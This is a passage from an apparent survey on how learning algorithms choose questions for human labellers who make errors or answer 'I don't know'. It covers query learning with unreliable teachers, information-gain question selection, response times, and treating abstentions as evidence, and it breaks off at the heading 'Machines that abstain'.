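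The size of the improvement doesn't carry over to other questions. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, so the figures don't show how much disagreement comes from wording in general. The workers also labelled the readings right after seeing them side by side, which may have made the differences clearer. But the experiment shows that a learner can reduce some disagreements by rewriting the question, and that individuals can usually recognise both readings, even though they choose only one when they have to give a single label.

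Agreement can be misleading too. Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, note that people sometimes give the same label to a pair of sentences while reading it differently. A learner would then not detect the misunderstanding until a later case where the two readings give different answers. Jayaweera and Dorr list ambiguous sentences, unclear instructions and differences between annotators as causes of disagreement, and report that no established method can tell these causes apart.

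A rewritten question must meet some conditions to help. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid clarification as one with exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer but is not a valid clarification, because it asks about a different character. Clarifications with the same answer count as the same, so a learner doesn't need to ask about readings that make no difference to the label.

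Tang and colleagues also found that models often have information about only some of the valid answers. A model with no information about the 1967 film has no basis for asking which film the user means. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method has the same weakness, because it looks only for questions that separate the solutions the model has generated. If all 20 solutions rest on the same misreading, every question it chooses will rest on that misreading too.

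For a borderline case, there may be no way to make the question clearer without changing what it asks. "Does this bird spend most of its day on water?" has a definite answer, but it is a different question from whether the bird counts as a "waterbird". When people agree on what a question means, know the relevant facts and still disagree or hesitate, further rewording won't help.

The dispute about the science curriculum comes from the wording of the rule. One version could forbid only false statements, and another could also forbid leaving out well-established theories. The three judges would probably agree about the curriculum under either version. Someone would still have to choose between the two versions, and the people who wrote the rule may never have considered the difference.

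## How can a learner allow for wrong answers when it chooses questions?

People sometimes answer wrongly even when a question is clear and has a right answer. They press the wrong key, miss a detail, or hesitate between two options and choose the worse one. In Baum's algorithm, one wrong answer at the midpoint permanently sends the search into the wrong half of the line. How a learner can allow for errors depends on how they arise.

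Errors are *independent* if the chance of a wrong answer is the same each time the learner asks, regardless of earlier answers. A *persistent error* recurs every time the learner repeats the question. Either kind may become more common near the concept's boundary, where a halving search asks most of its questions.

### What asking again can repair

If errors are independent, the learner can repeat each question and take the majority answer. If a person answers wrongly 10% of the time, a halving search with ten questions has a 35% chance of getting ten right answers. If the learner asks each question five times, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time, and the chance that all ten majorities are right rises to 92%. This takes 50 answers instead of ten, and further repetition can make the search as reliable as required.

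Near the boundary, a learner has to repeat a question very many times to get a reliable answer. The figures below come from the curve that Hu and colleagues used for pictures between a duck and a rabbit, with β = 20.

| Distance from the boundary | Chance of a wrong answer | Repetitions for a majority that is 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 7 |
| 0.01 | 45% | about 540 |
| 0.001 | 49.5% | about 54,000 |

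Near the boundary, moving a question ten times closer means repeating it about a hundred times as many times, and people won't look at the same picture 54,000 times.

The numbers in the table also apply only if people answer afresh each time. Someone who sees the same picture again a minute later may just remember their last answer. The learner could ask 540 different people instead, but the majority answer would then be the most common view, which can be wrong because people can share a mistake, as they did with the glossy surfaces in Prokott and colleagues' pictures.

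Repeating a question doesn't help with persistent errors, where a person gives the same wrong answer every time. Angluin and colleagues point out that these errors are also harder to detect. If someone answers the same question in two different ways, the learner knows that one answer is wrong. To detect a persistent error, it has to compare answers to different but related questions.

### Wrong answers that never change

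To study this case, Angluin and colleagues defined the *malicious membership query*. The answer may be right or wrong, and repeating the query always gets the same answer. An adversary chooses which inputs get wrong answers, up to a limit of ℓ inputs. People rarely try to mislead a learner, but a method that can handle the worst arrangement of ℓ errors can handle any other arrangement too.

Their main result is about rules called monotone DNF formulas, which apply to records with n yes-or-no entries. A record satisfies the rule if it has "yes" for every entry in at least one of m combinations, for example "fever and stiff neck, or chest pain". They proved that a learner can identify any such rule exactly, in time polynomial in n, m and ℓ, if it can ask both malicious membership queries and equivalence queries that always get correct answers. It needs on the order of m + ℓn equivalence queries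 and mn² + ℓn³ membership queries.

The learner first proposes a rule that always answers "no", and the teacher returns a record that should get a "yes". The learner then switches off the record's entries one at a time, keeping each change if the answer is still "yes". When it can't switch off any more, it adds the combination of entries still on to its rule and proposes the new rule. If a wrong answer made it switch off an entry that matters, the combination will accept too many records. The teacher can then return a record that the rule wrongly accepts, and the learner deletes every combination that accepts it. The learner also keeps all the teacher's counterexamples and, before asking a question, checks whether they already answer it.

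With 20 entries, five combinations and no errors, the learner needs at most five counterexamples and 1,050 membership queries in the worst case, according to the proof. With ten persistent wrong answers, the limits rise to 215 counterexamples and about 45,000 membership queries, out of roughly a million possible records.

Angluin and colleagues extended the result to any class of rules that a learner can efficiently learn from correct answers, provided that the rules can absorb a few exceptions without becoming much more complicated. Decision trees are one such class. Someone who always answers the same ten inputs wrongly behaves like someone who correctly follows a rule with ten exceptions. The learner runs the ordinary method, and if a counterexample contradicts an earlier answer, it starts again but keeps the counterexamples. Each restart exposes at least one wrong answer, so the learner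 restarts at most ℓ times.

Both proofs depend on the equivalence queries to correct the mistakes. Angluin had doubted that a human expert could answer these queries correctly, so the results don't show that a learner can recover the intended rule from one person's unreliable labels alone.

Limiting the number of errors also doesn't suit blended images, because too many slightly different blends lie near the boundary between a 5 and a 7. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995), in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, instead limited where errors can occur. Their method can learn the intersection of any two halfspaces, even if some answers about inputs close to the intersection's boundary are wrong. Such a rule answers "yes" only on the "yes" side of both flat boundaries. The method extends one of Baum's, which required both boundaries to pass through the origin.

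In this model, a learner rarely sees examples near the boundary, so mistakes there do little harm. This assumption is reasonable for a program that sorts neatly printed digits, but less so for one that reads hurried handwriting, where many digits are borderline.

### Two reasons why an answer may be hard to predict

A learner can also choose questions that people are less likely to get wrong. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied this with robots that show a person two movements and ask which is better. Each hypothesis is a set of weights, ω, on features such as speed and distance from obstacles. The weights give every movement ξ a reward R(ξ), and the usual *choice model* then predicts that the person will prefer ξ₁ to ξ₂ with probability

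P(ξ₁) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(ξ₂) − R(ξ₁))).

The person is likely to choose correctly if one movement is much better, and chooses at random if the two are equally good.

An older rule, *volume removal*, selects the question whose answer should rule out the largest share of the hypotheses. For a question Q with possible answers q, its score is

1 − Σ P(q | Q)²,

where P(q | Q) is the predicted probability of the answer q, averaged over the remaining hypotheses. With two options, the score reaches its maximum of 1/2 when both answers are equally likely.

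Bıyık and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that showing the same movement twice achieves this maximum. Every hypothesis predicts that the person will choose between identical movements at random, so each answer has a probability of one half, and the learner can't learn anything from the answer. Volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best question usually stops at another question before finding this one.

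Even when the two movements are different, the person may not be able to tell them apart. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, a robot needs to know how fast to reach for a plate, and all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second are equally likely to be right. To halve this range, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A correct answer would rule out half the speeds, but nobody can see the difference.

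The robot could divide the range at the same point by offering 2 and 8 metres per second. Suppose the person's ideal speed is 3, and the reward falls by one unit for each metre per second away from it. The choice model then predicts that they will choose correctly 55% of the time when offered 4.9 and 5.1, but 98% of the time when offered 2 and 8. So an easy question can be at least as useful as a hard one.

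Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing questions by information gain, which they write as

I(ω; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E_ω[H(q | ω, Q)].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the answer would still be if the robot knew the weights, averaged over the hypotheses. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently. For two identical movements, both terms are one bit, so the information gain is zero.

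Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely and predict opposite answers. The learner's uncertainty about the answer is then one bit. If people answer wrongly 10% of the time, their errors account for 0.47 bits of that uncertainty, and the question yields about 0.53 bits of information. If they answer wrongly 40% of the time, the errors account for 0.97 bits, and the question yields only about 0.03. The learner would need about 18 of these harder questions to gain as much information as from one easier question. It may therefore do better with an easier question, even one that divides the hypotheses unevenly. If 90% of the hypotheses predict one answer and 10% the other, a question that people always answer correctly still yields 0.47 bits.

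### How the two rules compared in tests

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on four simulated tasks, including driving a car, tossing an object into a basket and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. In each, 100 simulated people with randomly chosen weights answered according to the choice model. In some runs, they could also answer "About Equal". The model for these runs includes the smallest difference a person notices, which was set to one unit of reward. With this setting, a simulated person answers "About Equal" 46% of the time when the movements are equally good and 10% when one is better by three units.

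The table gives the average number of answers of each kind per simulated person, as a range over the four tasks.

| Rule | "About Equal" on offer? | Wrong answers | "About Equal" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume removal | No | 5.1 to 6.0 | none |
| Information gain | No | 2.8 to 3.5 | none |
| Volume removal | Yes | 2.0 to 2.8 | 10.7 to 11.4 |
| Information gain | Yes | 1.1 to 1.7 | 6.3 to 9.1 |

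Information gain led to fewer wrong answers and faster learning on every task. The extra option also reduced errors under both rules, and the "About Equal" answers were themselves useful. When the program ignored them, it learned more slowly on three of the four tasks. ("About Equal" is a judgment about two movements the person understands, unlike "I don't know".)

These simulations favour information gain, because the simulated people made errors as the learner assumed. The user study is a fairer test. Fifteen people took part in the driving and tossing tasks and 12 in the task with a real robot arm. Each answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule, without knowing which rule had produced each one. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options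 apart when answering these questions. At the end of those two tasks, they compared two movements, one learned from each rule's questions, and preferred the one from information gain (p < 0.05).

The study was small, and before the questions began, participants ranked the features by importance, which was meant to help them answer consistently. They rated only how easy each question was, so the study doesn't show whether they would have given the same answers again.

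A simulation suggests that information gain is a good rule for choosing questions, but not always the best. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a learner needed 958 random questions to bring its error in predicting preferences down to 10%, compared with 563 using information gain and 413 using a newer rule. The newer rule seems to do better because it produces more questions near the true boundary between preferring one option and the other. Its advantage might be smaller with real people, who find such close choices hard.

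### When to stop asking

Questions take up people's time, so Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost c(Q) from the information gain and choose the question with the largest

I(ω; q | Q) − c(Q).

The robot stops asking when even the best question has a negative value. If every question costs 0.2 bits, the one with 10% error is worth asking (0.53 − 0.2 = 0.33), but the one with 40% error isn't (0.03 − 0.2 = −0.17). The cost can also depend on the question. In one set of simulations, it was lower when the two movements differed mainly in a single feature, since such comparisons may be easier to interpret. ReQueST's penalty on improbable trajectories has a similar role.

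The 2019 paper gives proofs that this rule stops at the best time and that choosing the best next question each time comes close to the best possible sequence. A longer article, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), keeps the stopping rule but acknowledges that choosing each question by information gain is not guaranteed to come close to the best sequence, because one answer can make a later question more useful.

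This also affects the stopping rule, because its proof assumes that later questions are fixed in advance. Suppose a robot has to learn whether someone drinks tea or coffee, and whether they take milk in it. All four combinations are equally likely. "Tea or coffee?" yields one bit and has a cost of 1.1. "Do you take milk in your tea?" yields only half a bit, because coffee drinkers answer at random, and has a cost of 0.6. The same question about coffee has the same yield and cost. Each question's cost is higher than its yield, so a robot following the rule stops. But if it asked "Tea or coffee?" and then asked about milk in the right drink, it would gain two bits for a total cost of 1.7. The rule can therefore make a learner stop too early, though such cases may be uncommon, since the rule stopped at close to the best time in Bıyık and colleagues' simulations.

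### A scene that nobody can interpret

Information gain can favour easy questions only if the learner can predict which questions are easy. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited by how accurately it models the person. In the usual choice model, a question is hard only if the options differ little in reward. If the predicted difference is large, the model treats the question as easy, even if people can't tell what they are looking at.

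Suppose a learner constructs two videos that dissolve into a jumble of colours, as some of Rahtz and colleagues' videos did. People can only guess between them, so their answers give the learner no information. But if one hypothesis rates the first video 16 units higher and the other rates the second 16 units higher, the choice model predicts about one wrong answer in nine million. The question therefore appears to yield a full bit, the most a two-answer question can.

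The guess can also make the learner all but rule out the right hypothesis. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before, the learner will now consider one of them about nine million times as likely as the other, even though the answer was effectively a coin toss.

None of this was likely to come up in the user study, because every movement came from a simulator or a real robot arm, so people saw a car or an arm doing something physically possible. The study therefore supports using information gain for close comparisons between recognisable options, but it doesn't test the method on incomprehensible ones.

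One precaution is to assume that people guess at a fixed rate, whatever the question. If the assumed rate is 10%, even the clearest answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, so no single answer can change the odds between two hypotheses by more than a factor of 19. This limits the damage a wrong answer can do, but the learner will still ask about jumbled videos, because it assumes no more guessing on them than on any other question.

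To avoid such questions, the learner needs to estimate how often people will guess on each one. If 80% of people can't interpret a scene and guess, while the rest answer correctly, 40% of the answers will be wrong. The information gain is then 0.03 bits, so the learner will choose almost any other question instead. The learner can therefore use the formula to reject incomprehensible scenes, as long as the choice model accounts for guessing.

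Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, address a related problem. They point out that the usual model favours options that are far apart, and argue that people also find it hard to compare very dissimilar things. In their model, each person has an ideal point w, such as a favourite shade of blue, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. The probability of preferring p to q is

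Φ( (‖w − q‖² − ‖w − p‖²) / (σ₀ √(‖w − q‖⁴ + ‖w − p‖⁴)) ),

where Φ turns any number into a probability and σ₀ sets how noisy the answers are. The denominator grows as the options get further from the ideal, so the answers become less reliable.

Suppose the learner's best guess for the person's ideal is 0 on a scale, but the ideal is actually 1. The learner offers two options at equal distances on either side of 0.

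| Options | Correct answers, usual model | Correct answers, Nadagouda and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 and 0.1 | 60% | 75% |
| −1 and 1 | 98% | 98% |
| −10 and 10 | almost 100% | 75% |

Φ is the logistic function in both columns, with σ₀ = 0.25 in the new model and a noise parameter of 1 in the usual one. The new model favours a moderate distance, while the usual one favours the largest available. Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people become less reliable in this way, rather than deriving it from measurements of how people answer. The model also measures distance only in the learner's description of the options, so two videos can be close together there and still both look jumbled to a person.

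### Learning which questions are hard

A learner can also look for signs that people find a question difficult, such as how long they take to answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains the link between time and difficulty with the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard account of decisions in psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it clearly favours one. If one option is much better, the evidence builds quickly and the person answers sooner.

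*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a simple version of this model. The evidence starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting at an average rate v, the difference in reward between the options. The person chooses one option if the evidence reaches ½ first and the other if it reaches −½ first. The choices then follow the usual choice model, and the average time to decide is tanh(v/2) / (2v). If v is 8, people choose the better option 99.97% of the time, and if v is 16 they almost always do, so their choices hardly distinguish the two cases. Response times do distinguish them, because people decide twice as fast on average when v is 16.

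The same paper proves that a reward model can't, in general, adapt to new people from a few of their choices, but can if it also has their response times. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), each person has their own drift rates, so the same question can be easy for one person and hard for another. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds that collecting response times costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt the person.

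Response times can show when a choice was close, and Wei and colleagues' participants did take longer over digits they disagreed about. Response times are less reliable when the question is incomprehensible. Someone who can't make sense of two videos may study them for a long time, or may give up at once and press a key. Under the drift-diffusion model, that quick guess would count as a strong preference, so the learner would give it more weight. Slow answers can be misleading too, because a long video takes time to watch. Some versions of the model include a separate *non-decision time* for taking in the options, but this doesn't correct for quick guesses.

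Asking people how sure they are avoids this confusion, because someone who guessed quickly can still report that they guessed. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) describes a system that learns which vibration patterns a user likes. Users report their confidence in each comparison, and the system gives less weight to answers they are unsure about and chooses the next question by information gain. But stated confidence doesn't help when people are confidently wrong, like the human in Taylor and colleagues' example who sees something that looks like a sandwich from their angle.

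Repeating a sample of questions gives another estimate of the error rate. If errors are independent and occur with probability e, two answers to the same yes-or-no question will differ with probability 2e(1 − e), which is 18% for an error rate of 10% and 48% for an error rate of 40%. A learner could repeat a few questions of each kind, count how often the answers change, and work out how far to trust the rest. But repetition can't detect errors that people make every time, so a kind of question they always get wrong would appear perfectly reliable.

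All these signs are available only after the person has answered. To use them in choosing questions, the learner has to predict from earlier questions how hard a new one will be. It can probably do this for questions similar to those it has already asked. It has the least evidence when it constructs a new kind of scene, which is also where the usual choice model is most likely to be wrong.

The learner can also make a question easier by telling the person what to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has watched someone carry a cup of coffee, keeping it away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it came to people. The robot detects that it has learned little about that distance, shows the person two movements that differ in it, and asks them to focus on it. In simulations with few questions, aiming them at neglected features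 improved on the standard method by up to 30.8%. In a user study, choosing questions this way and explaining what to focus on both significantly improved what the robot learned, and each worked better with the other.

The method's choice model assumes that people who receive this instruction ignore every other feature. If the movement that stays further from people also tips the cup, some respondents will probably choose the other movement to avoid the spill, and the robot will conclude that they don't mind it coming close.

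## What should a learner do with "I don't know"?

A person who can't answer a question may guess, so the learner has to allow for wrong answers. If the person can say "I don't know" instead, the learner can at least identify which questions the person couldn't answer. The simplest response to such an *abstention* is to drop the question and ask another. Whether that is safe depends on why the person abstained and what the system will later do with similar inputs.

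### Leaving some inputs undecided

After the failure with blended digits, Angluin and colleagues defined the *limited membership query*. As in their malicious membership query, an adversary chooses a limited number of inputs, but the answer on those inputs is always "I don't know" instead of a wrong label.

They call a final rule *nonstrictly* correct if it matches the intended rule on every input except, possibly, those the person declined to label. They reason that if a person can't be sure whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the final rule calls it. *Strict* correctness requires a match on every input.

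Missing answers are never harder to deal with than persistent errors. A learner that can cope with wrong answers can replace every "I don't know" with "no", which at worst creates an error. Angluin and colleagues left open whether the reverse holds. For some simple rules, missing answers are clearly easier. Suppose two rules differ on one input. If the person always labels that input wrongly, the learner needs an equivalence query to discover the mistake. If the person says "I don't know", both rules are nonstrictly correct and the learner can return either. Angluin and colleagues proved that, when answers are missing but not wrong, a learner can find a rule with a single combination, such as "fever and stiff neck", or with a fixed number of combinations, without any equivalence queries.

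Strict correctness is also possible, but someone has to supply counterexamples, sometimes on the same inputs that the person could not label. The survey *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017) lists several other ways to limit missing answers. In one, "I don't know" may never exceed a set fraction of the answers so far.

### Missing answers at random

An adversary can hide exactly the answers the learner needs most, so the learner can cope with only a few omissions. Angluin and Slonim (1994) had earlier studied a milder case in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*. For each input, there is a probability p that the teacher will always say "I don't know". Otherwise, the teacher always answers correctly.

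Their example is a teacher helping a computer find verbs. In "Tom is running back for his school football team", "running" is a verb if Tom is hurrying back, but not if he plays running back. Without more context, the teacher can't tell which is meant.

For rules like "fever and stiff neck, or chest pain", the learner again switches off a record's entries one at a time to find out which ones matter. An "I don't know" leaves the learner unable to tell whether that entry matters, so Angluin and Slonim's learner also tries switching off several entries at once. Suppose three entries in the record are irrelevant. Switching off any one or any two of them should still get a "yes", and there are six ways to do that. The learner gets stuck only if the teacher answers "I don't know" to all six.

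If half of all answers are missing, the chance of that is 1 in 64. Over the whole search, the learner stops with three or more irrelevant entries at most 1 time in 32. If it tries switching off up to three entries at once, it stops with four or more irrelevant entries at most 1 time in about 8,000. It then adds every combination close to its stopping point to the rule, and counterexamples later remove the wrong ones. If p is at most one half, the expected number of questions is on the order of mn² for m combinations and n entries. For five combinations and 20 entries, that is about 2,000, up to a constant factor.

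Goldman and Mathais, in *Learning k-term DNF Formulas with an Incomplete Oracle*, later extended this to rules that can also require an entry to be "no". *Learning Monotone DNF from a Teacher That Almost Does Not Answer* extended it further, with a method that still works when nearly all answers are missing. The expected number of questions grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p)², so going from 90% to 99% missing multiplies it by a hundred.

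These methods still need correct answers to equivalence queries. Angluin and Slonim suggest that real outcomes could supply them. The learner predicts how a series of real cases will turn out, and each wrong prediction is a counterexample. This works for predicting whether a patient has an infection, but no later event will reveal whether a shore-feeding bird counts as a waterbird.

The random coin is also unrealistic, as Angluin and Slonim acknowledge. They think teachers are more likely to be unsure near the border of concepts such as handwritten characters, but they found random gaps much easier to analyse. The learner's method depends on each question going unanswered independently of similar ones. If the six records in the example all lie near the border, a person may well have no answer for any of them.

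### Learning where the teacher has no answer

A nonstrictly correct rule answers "yes" or "no" for every input, so users can't tell which answers reflect the person's view. In *Learning From a Consistently Ignorant Teacher* (Frazier, Goldman and colleagues, 1994), the learner has the harder task of reproducing the teacher's gaps too, by sorting every input into "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

Suppose a teacher accepts two rules for "waterbird" and can't choose between them. One counts birds that feed at the water, and the other counts birds that nest there. The teacher answers only when both rules give the same answer.

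| Bird | Feeding rule | Nesting rule | Teacher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds and nests at the water | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Feeds at the water, nests elsewhere | Yes | No | I don't know |
| Nests at the water, feeds elsewhere | No | Yes | I don't know |
| Feeds and nests elsewhere | No | No | No |

Under Angluin and colleagues' nonstrict standard, the learner could return the feeding rule, the nesting rule, a rule that requires both or a rule that accepts either, because all four match the teacher's definite answers. Frazier and colleagues' learner has to return the last column of the table, which in this example it can do by learning two ordinary rules. If it treats "I don't know" as "no", it learns "feeds and nests at the water", which covers the definite "yes" cases. If it treats "I don't know" as "yes", it learns "feeds or nests at the water", and everything outside that rule is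 a definite "no".

This approach can briefly describe a very large number of gaps. If each bird's record has 20 yes-or-no entries, there are about a million possible records, and the teacher says "I don't know" about half of them. A limit on the number of omissions would have to exceed 500,000, but two short rules describe them all.

The teacher has to be *consistent*, meaning that they never say "I don't know" to a question that earlier answers already settle. Suppose a rule can only become easier to satisfy as more entries are "yes". A teacher who says "yes" to a bird that only feeds at the water must also say "yes" to one that feeds and nests there. People may not always manage this, particularly if the two questions are far apart.

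Frazier and colleagues proved that several kinds of rule can still be learned despite gaps. Angluin and colleagues report that this includes cases where the gaps come from disagreement between a fixed number of decision trees. But gaps can make learning much harder. Rules built from many if-then statements (conjunctions of Horn clauses) become as hard to learn as general DNF formulas, for which no efficient method was known.

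### An abstention as evidence

So far an abstention has only been a missing label, or something to reproduce. It can also help the learner to find the right rule. Suppose one hypothesis, A, counts a bird as a waterbird if it spends at least half its day on water, while another, B, requires at least 90% of the day. The learner asks about a bird that spends exactly half its day there. If A is the person's rule, the bird is on the border, and the person says "I don't know" with probability 0.6. If B is the person's rule, the bird is clearly not a waterbird, and the person abstains with probability only 0.1. By Bayes' rule, after an abstention

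odds of A over B = earlier odds × 0.6 / 0.1.

The abstention multiplies the odds of A by six. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before, A now has a probability of 86%. If abstentions are independent under each hypothesis, a second one about a similar bird would raise this to 97%, even though the person has labelled neither bird.

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016), in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers*, built a search on this idea. Their labeller may abstain or answer wrongly, and it abstains at least as often near the boundary as farther away. To find a cut-off on a line, the learner repeatedly asks about the middle of the remaining interval and the points a quarter of the way in from each end. If the labeller answers significantly more often at the lower quarter point than at the middle, the cut-off must be closer to the middle than to that point, so the learner discards the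 lowest quarter of the interval. The learner also compares the numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, and uses whichever evidence becomes clear first.

Near the boundary, abstentions can be far more useful than labels. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, the cut-off is at 0.3 and the labeller abstains at x with probability 1 − √|x − 0.3|, which is 50% at a distance of 0.25 from the cut-off, 70% at 0.09 and 90% at 0.01. Suppose that at 0.01, where the labeller answers one question in ten, 49.5% of the answers are wrong. The learner would need roughly 10,000 answers, and so about 100,000 questions, to detect such a slight preference for the right label, but only on the order of ten questions to detect that the labeller has become more reluctant to answer.

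In general, the number of questions needed depends on how often the labeller answers and how accurate the labels are. If the labeller answers at distance Δ with probability Δ^α, and the labels beat chance by an amount proportional to Δ^β, the number needed for an error of ε falls from the order of ε^(−α−2β) to ε^(−α), ignoring logarithmic factors. The learner doesn't have to know α or β in advance.

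The gain disappears if the abstention rate is flat. In an example from Yan and colleagues, a labeller abstains 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Abstentions in that range don't help locate the cut-off, so the learner has to rely on the noisy labels. The method also relies on repeating questions, so it doesn't work with a person who always gives the same response to the same input.

### Do real abstentions help?

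*Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2019) makes the opposite assumption about what an abstention reveals. Its learner isn't given the rate at which a labeller will abstain on each kind of input, so it keeps two sets of probabilities, one for labelling rules and one for patterns of abstention, and initially treats them as independent. An earlier version of the work, *Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2017), specifies that an abstention then changes only the probabilities of the abstention patterns. An abstention can therefore help the learner avoid questions that won't get an answer, but it can't help it judge which labelling rule is more likely.

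One of their two methods asks about the input with the highest value of

1 − r² − (1 − r)² Σ p(y)²,

where r is the estimated chance of an abstention and p(y) is the learner's probability for the label y. If two labels are equally likely, a question that is sure to get an answer scores 0.5. The score rises to 0.67 when the chance of an abstention is one third, and is back at 0.5 when the chance is two thirds. The method can therefore prefer a question that the person may well decline, because it counts learning about the person's gaps as progress. This is sensible if the same person will label more data later. If the learner only needs the rule, some of those questions are wasted. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the method achieves at least 63% of the best possible average score on their combined measure of progress, which covers both rules and gaps.

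Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan (2026), in *Risk-optimal active learning with informative abstention*, let the chance of an answer depend on the rule itself. If r(y) is the chance that the person answers a question about input y, the question provides

r(y) J(y) + r(y) (1 − r(y)) q(y) q(y)ᵀ

in Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine unknown quantities. J(y) is the information in a label, so the first term is the value of a label multiplied by the chance of getting one. The second term is the information in whether the person answers at all. In it, q(y) measures how much the log-odds of an answer would change if the unknown quantities changed slightly. The term is zero if the person is certain to answer or certain to abstain, because the response is then no surprise.

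The learner doesn't know, among other things, how often this person abstains in general or how strongly uncertainty affects them. If these unknowns could explain any change in the abstention rate that a different rule would cause, abstentions give the learner no information about the rule.

In their main example, people abstain more often when the correct label is less certain. An abstention exactly at the boundary then gives little direct evidence of where the boundary is, because the abstention rate levels off at its peak there and a small shift in the boundary would hardly change it. An abstention some way to either side is more informative, because the rate is rising or falling there. Yan and colleagues' search also gets its evidence by comparing abstention rates at different distances.

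Setoudehtazangi and McLachlan tested this in simulations where people answered 40% of questions on average but only 16% at the boundary. A learner that always asked where it was least certain got answers to about 20% of its questions. After 900 questions, its error was 0.063 percentage points above the lowest possible, compared with 0.033 for choosing questions at random. The new method got answers to about 40% of its questions and reduced the excess error to 0.017 points. A simpler method, which accounted for the chance of getting an answer but didn't treat an abstention as evidence, reached 0.018. Most of the improvement in these simulations therefore came from avoiding questions that people were unlikely to answer.

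To isolate the effect of the evidence in abstentions, they removed only the term for it from the score used to choose questions. The term made a statistically clear difference in one setting, reducing the excess error by about 23% when abstentions depended moderately on uncertainty and the learner could ask 900 questions.

They also used real abstentions by ten people who had sorted 2,999 consumer complaints by product. Each of the ten answered between 75% and 97% of the time. Together they answered 97% of the complaints that a classifier found easiest and 83% of those it found hardest, so abstention was modestly linked to difficulty. With 600 questions added to the initial 300, the new method had an error of 23.1%, and the simpler method that only considered the chance of an answer had 23.2%. With 150 added questions, asking where the classifier was least certain did better (24.6% against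 25.8%). When someone answered, the experiment used the official category instead of the person's own label, so it doesn't show how the methods would handle mistakes.

### People who need to see more cases first

An abstention may also be temporary. Huang, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany*, describe someone sorting web pages into those about basketball and those about other things. The person has no trouble until a page about basketball jerseys comes up. After a few more pages like it, the person suddenly decides how to treat basketball clothing in general, and then labels all such pages without hesitation. Kulesza and colleagues had observed this in an earlier experiment, where people sorting pages about travel, for example, reached separate decisions about photography, rental cars and medical tourism.

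In Huang and colleagues' model, the person can't at first label any input in an unknown region. Each question about that region has a probability β of producing an "epiphany", after which the person can label everything in it. If β is 0.02, an epiphany takes 50 questions on average. An abstention doesn't change the learner's hypotheses, but the question may still bring the person closer to a decision.

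The number of extra questions this requires depends on where the unknown region lies. In one simulation, the cut-off was at 0.5. When the unknown region ran from 0.4 to 0.6, the number of extra questions grew almost in proportion to 1/β, because the learner couldn't find the cut-off until the person had made up their mind. When the region ran from 0.7 to 0.9, β made almost no difference, because the learner asks only about inputs on which its remaining hypotheses disagree, and answers about other inputs soon removed any disagreement there.

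They found the same with handwritten digits, where the learner had to separate 5s from all other digits. When the simulated person could not at first label 3s, which look similar to 5s, and epiphanies were very rare, the learner could not get its error down to 4% within 13,000 questions. When the person could not at first label 1s instead, the learner needed far fewer questions and β had little effect.

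Huang and colleagues suggest helping people decide sooner by showing them a whole screen of examples without asking for labels. They also note that real people may come to doubt a decision they have made, which their model doesn't allow.

### When the system has to act on those inputs

The learner in Huang and colleagues' model can also finish without any epiphany. If the unknown region contains only half as many future inputs as the learner is allowed to get wrong, the learner can mislabel the whole region and still meet its target. This is the best case for ignoring abstentions, because the inputs are rare and a mistake on one counts no more than any other mistake.

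But Angluin and colleagues' reason for ignoring them is weaker than it looks, even for blurred digits, because a label can still matter when a reader is unsure of it. A reader may be unable to tell whether a digit on an envelope is a 5 or a 7, but the writer meant one of them, and the letter will go astray if the machine picks the other. The sorting office would rather set the envelope aside.

The danger is greater when a system chooses its own actions, because its planning can make rare cases common, as it could have in ReQueST's navigation task. Suppose that for 1% of plans, a person can't say whether the plan is safe, and a nonstrictly correct rule classifies all of these plans as safe. If the plans with the highest predicted benefit are in that 1%, the system will choose one of them every time.

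A three-way rule avoids this by keeping the undecided inputs separate, so the designers can choose what the system does with them. For permissions, the natural choice is to treat "I don't know" as "no". If acting wrongly is 20 times as bad as wrongly holding back, the system should act only when it is more than 95% sure that acting is right. The system will rarely be that sure when acceptable rules disagree about a case.

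However, some situations have no safe default. A system that looks after patients must either continue or stop care for a living human body with no brain, and both are actions. Treating every "I don't know" as "no" also makes a system useless if people abstain often, as the teacher did for half the birds.

### Machines that abstain

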